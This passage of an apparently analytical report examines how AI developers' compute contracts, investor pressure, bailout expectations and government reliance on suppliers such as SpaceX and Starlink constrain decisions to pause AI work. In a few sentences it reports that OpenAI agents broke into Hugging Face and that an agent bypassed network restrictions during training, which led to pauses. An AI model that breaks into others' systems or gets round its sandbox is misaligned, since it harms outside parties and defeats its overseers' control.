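This protection was real but depended on the creditors. In 1968 Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the authority into a new state transport agency. Chase Manhattan Bank, which represented the bondholders and was run by the governor's brother David, sued to stop the merger, then settled in exchange for better terms for the bondholders. Moses could not enforce the bondholders' contract himself, so he lost his power when the bank settled.

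Courts can still hold governments to such promises. In 1962, New York and New Jersey promised the bondholders of another agency, the Port Authority, that they would limit the agency's spending on loss-making railways. Twelve years later they repealed the promise because they wanted to improve public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the repeal in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977).

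AI developers' contracts probably give them less protection against governments than Robert Moses's bond covenants gave him. The constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies to states, not Congress, and an earlier lease does not usually exempt a private company from a new safety law. None of the reported terms obliges Anthropic to train or release a model. If Congress ordered a halt, Anthropic would have to obey, but it might still owe rent on chips it was not using.

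The contracts are more likely to constrain Anthropic's own future boards. Directors whom the trust elects in 2030 would be bound by the Amazon contract until 2036 and some leases until 2045. They would keep the formal authority to order a long halt, but it could be expensive under terms that an earlier board helped to set. If the halt caused Anthropic to miss its revenue conditions with Broadcom, the company would pay an extra four percentage points of interest on $42 billion in notes, or about $1.7 billion a year, on top of the dilution from cheap shares.

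They could also negotiate. Broadcom might relax the revenue conditions if it feared that enforcing them would push Anthropic towards default, because Broadcom would then owe money on its guarantees. Even when a developer's creditors could legally resist a change, they may, like Moses's, accept it if somebody pays them enough or the alternative is worse.

### Did capital stop developers from slowing down in 2026?

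Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors will not let AI companies slow down, because they have bet on speed and cannot take back the money already spent. Amodei has similarly complained that proposals for even slight restraint put trillions of dollars of capital against him. Anthropic made a related argument about competition when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), it said that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead.

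Both companies nevertheless slowed some of their work later that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

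These appear to have been management's decisions, made after embarrassing failures and warnings from staff. A company whose agents have just broken into another business may lose more by continuing than by pausing, so OpenAI's investors had reason to accept a delay. The August pause did not visibly ruin OpenAI's business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's existing Astra model was impressive. Shelving the successor may have reduced OpenAI's later sales, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

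Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has also held back the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. The company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research on making future models more capable.

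The delay uses scarce staff time and reduces Anthropic's lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June.

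Amodei described the delays in launching models as "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but gave no figure. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, probably about two-thirds of it on training, research and internal use. At that rate, six weeks of computing for those purposes would cost roughly $1.7 billion. The amount wasted should be much smaller, because smaller-scale research continues and Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers who are waiting for capacity. Compute commitments therefore put pressure on a developer to earn revenue from its chips, which it can do without training the next model immediately.

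Investors did not punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that funds tracking a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The public filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and investors still put $81 billion into the offering in November, which is probably better evidence that they accepted it. But the disclosure was in 93 pages of risk factors, and many buyers may have missed it or thought the delay too short to matter.

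According to the same commentary, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. The author still believes that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic would have given up very little if the model would not have been ready to train until January anyway. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but doesn't explain why he expects the company to recognise this in time.

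In 2026, managers at two leading companies delayed work for weeks or months, and investors did not reverse their decisions, though at Anthropic the founders' votes made a reversal difficult. These cases are enough to reject the strong claim that capital always prevents a developer from slowing down. They do not settle the weaker and more plausible claim that capital makes long halts very hard, and they did not test whether an outsider could impose a halt that managers opposed.

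Anthropic's finances suggest that it could stop developing new models for longer than its commitments seem to allow. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion during the halt, it would take in about $67 billion a year. Its five largest deals with stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year at full delivery, leaving a gap of about $36 billion a year before wages and other expenses. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which could cover that gap alone for about four years.

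But if rivals kept improving their models, customers would switch to them during those four years. Anthropic's revenue would probably fall long before its cash ran out, and lenders might withdraw some of the credit. With no revenue at all, the same liquidity would cover those five deals for only about 17 months. How long a developer can afford to stop therefore depends heavily on whether its competitors stop too.

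A harder test could come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to extend its delay. SpaceX expects to deliver its full capacity in December, and more of Broadcom's equipment arrives during 2027, so each extra month without a new model will probably cost more than the last.

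## Economic exposure and the expectation of rescue

Anthropic's suppliers chose to tie their money to the company. Many other people would lose money if a large AI company failed, even though they have never dealt with one. Their pension funds may own its shares, or their insurers may have lent money for its data centres. A government that answers to these people may rescue a company that it would otherwise let fail, and may hesitate to punish one that has broken the law.

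### Banks that were too big to fail or to prosecute

When the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September 2008, lenders panicked. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG, and within weeks Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time and is now one of Anthropic's trustees, later explained in written testimony that the consequences of a disorderly failure "greatly outweigh the costs of avoiding the failure in some way" (quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2026).

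A company can borrow more cheaply if its lenders expect the government to rescue it, even if no rescue ever happens. Suppose a bank borrows $100 billion and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure in which its lenders would lose 60 per cent. The lenders need an extra 3 per cent a year in interest, or $3 billion, to cover that risk. If they think the government would repay them in half of such failures, they need only half as much, so the bank saves $1.5 billion a year.

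The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2014 that this subsidy had recently been worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Congress's auditors found in the same year that the American banks' advantage had been large during the crisis but had since shrunk or reversed. Estimates vary widely because nobody can observe what a bank would pay to borrow if its lenders were certain it would not be rescued.

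Fear of a bank's collapse can also protect it from prosecution. In December 2012, HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through the bank. It paid $1.9 billion, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if HSBC improved. The following March, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the national or even the world economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute. But a 2016 report by Republican congressional staff found that the department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute HSBC.

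Better preparation might have made a prosecution safer. In 2014, two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and stayed in business, partly because prosecutors had first checked that regulators would not take away their licences.

### How exposed is the economy to AI?

The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of that year, although it made up about 4 per cent of the economy. The figure is now old and includes much besides AI. It also exaggerates what the country would lose without AI, because much of the equipment is imported. Furman added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow.

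The stock market is more directly exposed. In October 2026, someone with $100,000 in a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had about $8,000 in Nvidia. AI-linked companies make up nearly half of the index, according to JPMorgan figures reported by Common Dreams. If those companies halved in value and the rest held steady, this saver would lose almost $25,000 without having chosen to invest in AI. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported that AI-related companies had already produced about 80 per cent of that year's American stock market gains.

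Share prices can fall a long way without causing a banking crisis, since a company does not have to repay its shareholders. Debt is more dangerous. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and turns out to be worth $5 billion. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $5 billion. If they paid $2 billion and the company borrowed the rest, they lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Those lenders may then refuse to lend to unrelated businesses, or fail.

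In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought that an AI crash need not spread through the financial system, because companies were funding the boom mainly with equity. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts his view with the IMF's warnings a year later. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, now issue 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals involving about $650 billion in debt. Roughly half of that debt is linked to the companies that received the investments, which tend to have weaker finances than their backers, and some of it does not appear on their balance sheets (Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*).

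The European Central Bank is similarly worried about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). If AI earns less than investors hope, the euro area's insurers and pension funds could be especially exposed, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

In the IMF's scenario, an AI crash would leave global output about 0.4 per cent lower by 2028, and most banks would cope, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. That loss would be serious, but much smaller than the one that followed the 2008 banking crisis. It might still frighten a government that faces an election.

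AI companies can also endanger the financial system by continuing to operate. In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, issued a warning about cyberattacks that use frontier models (MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026)). A finance minister concerned about financial stability might therefore have reason to restrict a developer as well as to protect it.

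### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of a large American chipmaker resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. She was an executive at a foreign company that investigators suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. Suppose the American government then helped to reverse the chipmaker's decision about who should run it.

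By Friday 20 November, Nvidia had lost $1.5 trillion in market value. Its shares fell more than 12 per cent that day alone, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was looking into possible accounting problems (Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*). Savers lost money because of the investigation before it had established anything.

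Nvidia's board had just rejected an offer from Huang to return. But President Trump's allies told him that Huang was "too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, *Too big to fail*, 2026), and on Sunday Trump publicly called for his reinstatement. Vice President JD Vance worked to give the board the assurances it needed that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure*, 2026). The board reinstated him unanimously on Monday. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent, adding $952 billion to its value in a day.

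Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, Nvidia's directors used their formal authority to reverse their own decision. Trump told reporters that his intervention had "stopped a market collapse" (RealClearPolitics' *Trump* (2026)), but he also had other reasons to help Huang. Huang is his friend, Trump owned Nvidia shares and gained up to $15 million from their rise, and he and Vance valued Huang as a champion of open AI models. The case shows that a government can use fear of a crash to protect an executive, but not that the fear alone would have been enough.

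Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* disputes that there was no alternative. Seven days of falling prices had only returned the American stock market to roughly where it began the year. Anthropic had completed the largest public offering in history while Huang was away, and Nvidia was still making chips. Investors were also uneasy because Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, had promised to be "disciplined and selective" about new deals. Nvidia supports many of its customers, and its guarantees could cost as much as $118 billion. Shareholders probably feared that this support would shrink, although a more cautious board might have been right to reduce it.

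The assurance about criminal charges resembles the HSBC case, but it did not end the investigations. The Justice Department was still leading a criminal inquiry that involved Megaspeed, and the SEC continued its own. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said Nvidia should keep investigating whether it had complied with export controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about chip sales to China, which he denied. The hearing did not establish that he or Nvidia had committed a crime (IBTimes UK, *Trump Mocks Elizabeth Warren's Ancestry Claims in 400-Word Rant*).

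During the hearing, Trump wrote that investigators should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang must be allowed to continue if they found nothing important. He added that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse" (The New Republic's *Trump Crashes Out Over Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Hearing*). A prosecutor could still charge Huang, but would know that Trump might blame them for the next fall in the market.

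A large fall in share prices is also a poor measure of the harm a prosecution would do. Some of the loss may reverse within days, and some may correct a price that was too high because investors did not know about the misconduct. An official who counts the whole fall as damage to the public will be too reluctant to prosecute.

The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* calls the episode a personal bailout that cost taxpayers nothing. The Korea Times' *Chips too big to fail* (2026) argues that the lack of any apparent cost made the episode more dangerous than the rescues of 2008. The second view seems more persuasive, because a rescue that needs no public money does not need a vote in Congress. Such a rescue could also encourage other executives to make themselves hard to replace. Hindustan Times suggests that an executive who expects to need a rescue should discourage succession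 planning and make large deals depend on personal friendships.

### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

A year earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had raised the possibility of government help more openly. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, she said that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for AI infrastructure. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He argued that if OpenAI failed, other companies would go on serving customers.

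David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, agreed. He promised there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Later that month, however, he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that the country couldn't afford to go backwards. Both statements may have been sincere, since a government can be willing to let any one developer fail and still feel it has to protect the industry. But lenders might not see much difference between the two if one developer's failure would also damage its suppliers and rivals.

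The retraction covered only guarantees for data centres. In October 2025, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, says that OpenAI has proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. After Huang's return, Trump also raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, which had already agreed in 2025 to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling one type of chip to China. Such stakes and revenue deals give taxpayers a share of the profits, but the government also loses money when it restricts the company.

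Lenders do not appear to count on a rescue for every AI company. CoreWeave, a cloud provider backed by Nvidia, has about $50 billion in debt. Insuring its debt against default recently cost 13.14 per cent a year, and some of its bonds yielded almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters figures that Horowitz cites in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. Lenders who confidently expected the government to repay them would accept much less. The cost of insuring AI-related bonds also kept rising after Huang's return, so his rescue did not convince bond investors that the government would cover their losses. Lenders may still expect more help for Nvidia or OpenAI than for CoreWeave.

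### Would a rescue save the service or its owners?

Politicians and commentators on both the left and the right already oppose an AI bailout. House progressives drafted a resolution in October 2026 that would have Congress refuse money to companies facing collapse because of AI and instead help the Americans those companies had harmed (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). Horowitz, a conservative, makes a similar case against repeating the 2008 bailouts. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist companies' demands for help. These opponents would have little need to commit themselves in advance unless they expected strong pressure for a bailout.

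Their opposition may make help less visible instead of preventing it. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation or tax relief. They count as covert bailouts a Senate bill that would make it easier to build data centres and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. This definition is rather broad, because a government can support an industry without trying to save a failing company. But whether or not the liability limits count as a bailout, they would reduce what a developer has to pay for causing harm.

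A government can also save a service without saving its owners. In September 2008, American regulators seized Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, and sold its business to JPMorgan. Its branches opened the next day and depositors lost nothing, but the shareholders lost almost everything. Other cases turned out differently:

| Case | What kept running | What happened to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
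| Washington Mutual, 2008 | Its branches and accounts, under JPMorgan | They lost almost everything |
| Citigroup, 2008 | The whole bank, with government money | They kept a much smaller share of the bank |
| General Motors, 2009 | Most of its car production, with government money | They lost almost everything |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Its business, which had never stopped | They gained $952 billion in a day |

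An AI developer's models and data centres would survive its bankruptcy. Under American law, the company could usually keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and could cancel leases it no longer wanted. Chip and cloud companies that were owed money under those leases would have to claim it alongside other creditors. Shareholders would probably get nothing, but customers might notice no change except a new name on their bills. If this worked, a minister could protect hospitals that used the developer's models without protecting its investors.

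Selling a failed AI developer might not go smoothly. Somebody would have to pay for electricity and computing until the sale, and engineers whose shares had become worthless might leave. The company would also have to protect its models from theft while losing staff. A short government loan could cover the running costs, and the government could still insist that shareholders take their losses, as it did at General Motors. Somebody would have to plan the handover before the crisis.

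Selling a failing developer could also reduce competition. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Few companies could afford to buy a frontier developer, and the most likely buyers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital that had kept two competing suppliers might end up with one company owning both. Competition authorities could object, but governments are less inclined to listen in an emergency. In 2008, the British government set aside competition concerns so that Lloyds could buy the failing bank HBOS.

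A crash could ruin many investors and still leave customers more dependent on the companies that survived. A new owner can replace reckless managers or pay overdue bills, but it cannot help an authority that wants to stop the model itself, because the same hospitals would still rely on it.

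## Governments that rely on a private supplier

A government can regulate a company, investigate it and cancel its contracts, and still come to depend on it as much as any hospital does. This can happen through ordinary purchasing, when officials keep picking the cheapest or most reliable bidder and the losing bidders fall further behind until, after some years, nobody else can do the work. Something close to this happened to the United States government with SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk controls.

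### How SpaceX became hard to replace

SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the mid-2000s the dominant company was United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX overtook ULA in annual government launches only in 2021, according to Defense Daily's *ULA Launch Failure Sets Back U.S. Space Force's Launch Diversity Effort*. Competition ended the government's reliance on ULA, but this took more than a decade and left the government relying on SpaceX instead.

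NASA has used SpaceX rockets for seven of every ten launches since 2020, according to *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (Dreier, 2026). The military also buys most of its launches from SpaceX, though it has tried to keep a second supplier. For 2026, the Space Force gave SpaceX five missions for $714 million (an average of $143 million each) and ULA two for $428 million ($214 million each), according to Payload's *SpaceX Wins the Bulk of Space Force's 2026 Launch Contracts*. The missions differed, so the averages are not a fair comparison of prices, but an official who cared only about that year's budget might well have wanted to give SpaceX all seven.

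### The quarrel of June 2025

Musk endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and worked in his administration until late May 2025. They then fell out, with Trump withdrawing a Musk associate's nomination to lead NASA and Musk attacking Trump's budget bill. Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* (2025) reports that on 5 June Trump suggested he could terminate the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", but wrote about five hours later that it would not.

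SpaceX's Dragon carries NASA's astronauts to and from the International Space Station. Without it, NASA would have had to rely on Russia's Soyuz or on Boeing's Starliner, which had persistent technical problems. NASA would also have needed a new plan for bringing the station down safely in 2031, because the existing one depends on Dragon.

SpaceX had a lot to lose as well. Its contract to carry astronauts and supplies to the station was worth about $5 billion, and the Defense Department had awarded it $7.6 billion since 2003, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) sent two days after the quarrel. Musk's car company, Tesla, lost $152 billion in market value on the day of the quarrel. Each man had threatened something that would have hurt his own side, and neither carried it out. Musk's exit threat lasted only an afternoon, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done,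 but it did show how few alternatives NASA had.

Warren asked the White House which other companies could do SpaceX's work and what penalties the government could impose if SpaceX broke its contracts. Her letter mentioned calls to take control of the company under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. It also mentioned the government's legal power to use SpaceX's patents without a licence. These powers would probably have helped less than they seem to, because the government would still need SpaceX's engineers to cooperate after a seizure, and would need years to build a spacecraft using the patents.

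### The contract review

On 9 June the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. Each agency had to list the value of every contract and whether a competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Contract value and the availability of competitors are close to Emerson's two sources of dependence, so the scorecards roughly measured how far the government depended on SpaceX.

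The stated purpose of the review was to find waste, but GDN Online quotes a person familiar with the order who said the review was "for political ammunition", so that the administration could move fast if Trump decided to act against Musk. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that officials concluded most of the contracts were essential to the Defense Department and NASA. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* reports that only a few could face further scrutiny.

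The review is unusually direct evidence of dependence, because officials looked for a way to punish a supplier and reportedly found that the government relied on it too heavily to do so. However, the accounts come from anonymous sources, and the agencies that filled in the scorecards were SpaceX customers with strong reason to call their contracts essential. It was also unclear whether the government could lawfully cancel the contracts, and Trump may have lost interest in doing so as the quarrel cooled.

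Trump also had milder options. Pentagon officials considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. A government can withhold future contracts to punish a supplier without interrupting current work it depends on, but this only helps if another supplier can build what the government wants next.

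### Losing a supplier without a quarrel

The U.S. government's alternatives to SpaceX worsened in 2026. ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, had a booster problem in February, and the Space Force stopped using it for national security missions. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded in May. Washington Technology's *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* (2026) concluded that this left SpaceX with a monopoly on heavy launches, at least temporarily. The Pentagon had budgeted for nearly 100 national security launches over five years.

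In October the Space Force moved six missions from ULA to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). ULA kept its contracts and will fly later missions in exchange (The Vanguard USA, *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*, 2026). The swap lets urgent satellites launch without waiting for ULA's Vulcan rocket, and it takes no business away from the only other company that has flown such missions. But on 15 November Vulcan failed about ten minutes into a commercial flight and lost 40 Amazon satellites.

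SpaceX, meanwhile, has become less interested in launching for other people. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* quotes its 2026 prospectus as warning that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts". It wants to put AI data centres in orbit and expand Starlink, its satellite internet service. Dreier reports that SpaceX will wind down Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy once its much larger rocket, Starship, flies reliably. The main options in mid-November were these:

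| Rocket | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy | SpaceX | Flying, but SpaceX plans to wind them down |
| Starship | SpaceX | Has reached orbit and returned, but cannot yet release most military or NASA payloads |
| Vulcan | ULA | Failed on 15 November |
| New Glenn | Blue Origin | Blue Origin hopes to fly it again in January |
| Neutron | Rocket Lab | First flight due in 2027 |
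| Nova Block 2 | Stoke Space | First flight due in 2029 |

SpaceX also intends to wind down Dragon, which would leave NASA relying on Starliner for trips to low Earth orbit after 2030. Musk threatened in anger to withdraw Dragon in 2025, and NASA may now lose it through a business decision. SpaceX would be acting to make more money from its own satellites and not to punish the government, as in Lindblom's account of investment. Existing contracts should give the government some protection, and Dreier expects SpaceX to keep some Falcon capacity for it, though how much and for how long is unclear.

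Replacing a supplier could take a long time. Even before ULA's Vulcan rocket failed, the research firm Quilty Space had projected a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030 (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). According to the firm, established rocket makers have typically made their first launches two to four years late, and new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Quilty expects 44 missions to face capacity constraints in 2028. Flying them all would take 15 new companies, each launching three times a year.

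The Pentagon has lent Stoke Space and Rocket Lab $150 million each to build up their facilities, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9*. The Space Force says it uses several providers so that problems with one rocket don't affect national security, and that it expects those providers to be able to launch its missions in the coming months. It could be right, since early signs suggest that the engines on ULA's Vulcan rocket were sound but weren't getting enough fuel. However, ULA may also have to get the rocket certified again.

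Nobody counted how many of the 27 agencies in the example shared a supplier. The Space Force counted its suppliers and paid for a second one, but still ended up depending on SpaceX because the second supplier's rocket did not work when needed.

### Starlink near Kherson

Ukraine has no legal authority over SpaceX, but its army has relied on Starlink for communications since early in the war with Russia. In July 2025, Reuters published an investigation into a Starlink outage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region in southern Ukraine (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). RBC-Ukraine reports that SpaceX staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

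Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that the shutdown disconnected surveillance drones and left artillery units struggling to aim. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that the army's attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav "failed" as a result. Ukraine later retook the town and Kherson city, so the shutdown seems to have delayed the advance but not stopped it.

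SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Ukrainian officials and advisers confirmed that the service had failed near the front, so the outage is better established than the claim that Musk ordered it. The sources for that claim were anonymous and spoke about events nearly three years old. The claim about Beryslav comes from one official, and the Ukrainian army may have wanted to blame the outage for its failure to surround the enemy.

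If the sources are right, a private citizen affected a battle between two states without authorisation from Ukraine or the United States. SpaceX might reply that a company offering internet access near a front line has to decide where the service works. The shutdown probably reached areas under Russian control too, and in 2024 Warren complained of reports that Russian forces were using Starlink terminals. A supplier in that position cannot avoid affecting the war, so a government has good reason to settle such questions with it in advance.

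The outage damaged Ukraine's trust in Starlink but did not end its dependence. Ukraine was still using the service on the battlefield in July 2025, according to Semafor. That March, the European Union had recommended that its members develop their own providers, partly to support Ukraine.

### What a supplier can do with its position

Musk's post about Dragon was a threat to refuse service, and the reported order over Kherson was an actual refusal. A refusal can do great harm within hours. It also gives the customer an obvious reason to look for another supplier, and a government with authority over the company may seize it in response.

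A supplier can instead keep the service running and attach conditions to it, which Marciniak calls private governance. Terms of service can determine which uses a company permits, how long it keeps data and when it may suspend an account. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centred on such terms. A government can reasonably object that a private company should not decide which lawful policies the government may carry out. The company can reply that it is free to choose what it sells, and that the government read the conditions before signing. This reply is convincing while other suppliers are available, but less so once a ministry has rebuilt its work around one company's product.

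A supplier need not do anything to deter a government from punishing it if the punishment would hurt the government too much. During the contract review, SpaceX did not have to threaten anyone, because officials worked out for themselves what they would lose by cancelling. This dependence can also protect a company from punishment for something unrelated to its service, such as fraud, much as HSBC's size may have protected it from prosecution. But it gives the company no way to obtain anything new. SpaceX could be safe from cancellation and still be unable to make the Space Force buy an unwanted rocket.

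A government can deal with a supplier's refusal through a law that compels supply, if the supplier's staff obey it. It can deal with unwelcome terms by negotiating before it signs the contract. Neither defence makes the supplier easier to punish. For that, the government needs a replacement that works.

### When the supplier's home government gives the order

A foreign government that relies on an American company also relies on the United States. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the resulting power "weaponized interdependence". Global networks often run through a few hubs, such as the system banks use to send payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises this idea and applies it to AI.

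For AI, the hubs are a few developers and the cloud companies that run their models. Suppose a foreign ministry uses an American model to draft its negotiating positions. The American government could order the developer to stop serving the ministry, or might try to find out what the ministry had asked. The developer may want neither, since it would lose a customer and frighten others, but it must obey the law of the country where it operates. In June 2026, an American export control order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

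Foreign customers can therefore lose the service if either the supplier or the supplier's government decides to cut them off. If a ministry estimates the yearly chance of this at 2 per cent for the supplier and 3 per cent for the government, the chance of at least one cut-off in ten years is about 40 per cent. Indonesia runs its immigration service on Amazon's cloud, so it has to trust both Amazon and the US government.

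International bodies are in a similar position. In 2025, a dispute arose over the Microsoft email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, and Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. Even if the denial is accurate, the court cannot be sure what Microsoft would do under a direct order from the American government, and Microsoft may not be able to promise continued service.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to build a way around it. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies never fully believe assurances of continued access, and they expect the problem to be worse with AI because private companies also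 answer to shareholders and creditors. US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s were even less effective. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up by 2000.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Frontier AI is probably harder to duplicate than encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that spends $1 billion to match a leading training effort today would have to spend between $8 billion and $43 billion three years later, and most countries cannot keep up with such increases for long.

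Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think most states should aim to control their own data and the running of models, instead of trying to train the best ones. Open-weight models make this possible. Their developers publish the models' numerical weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The copy still works if the developer or its government later changes its mind.

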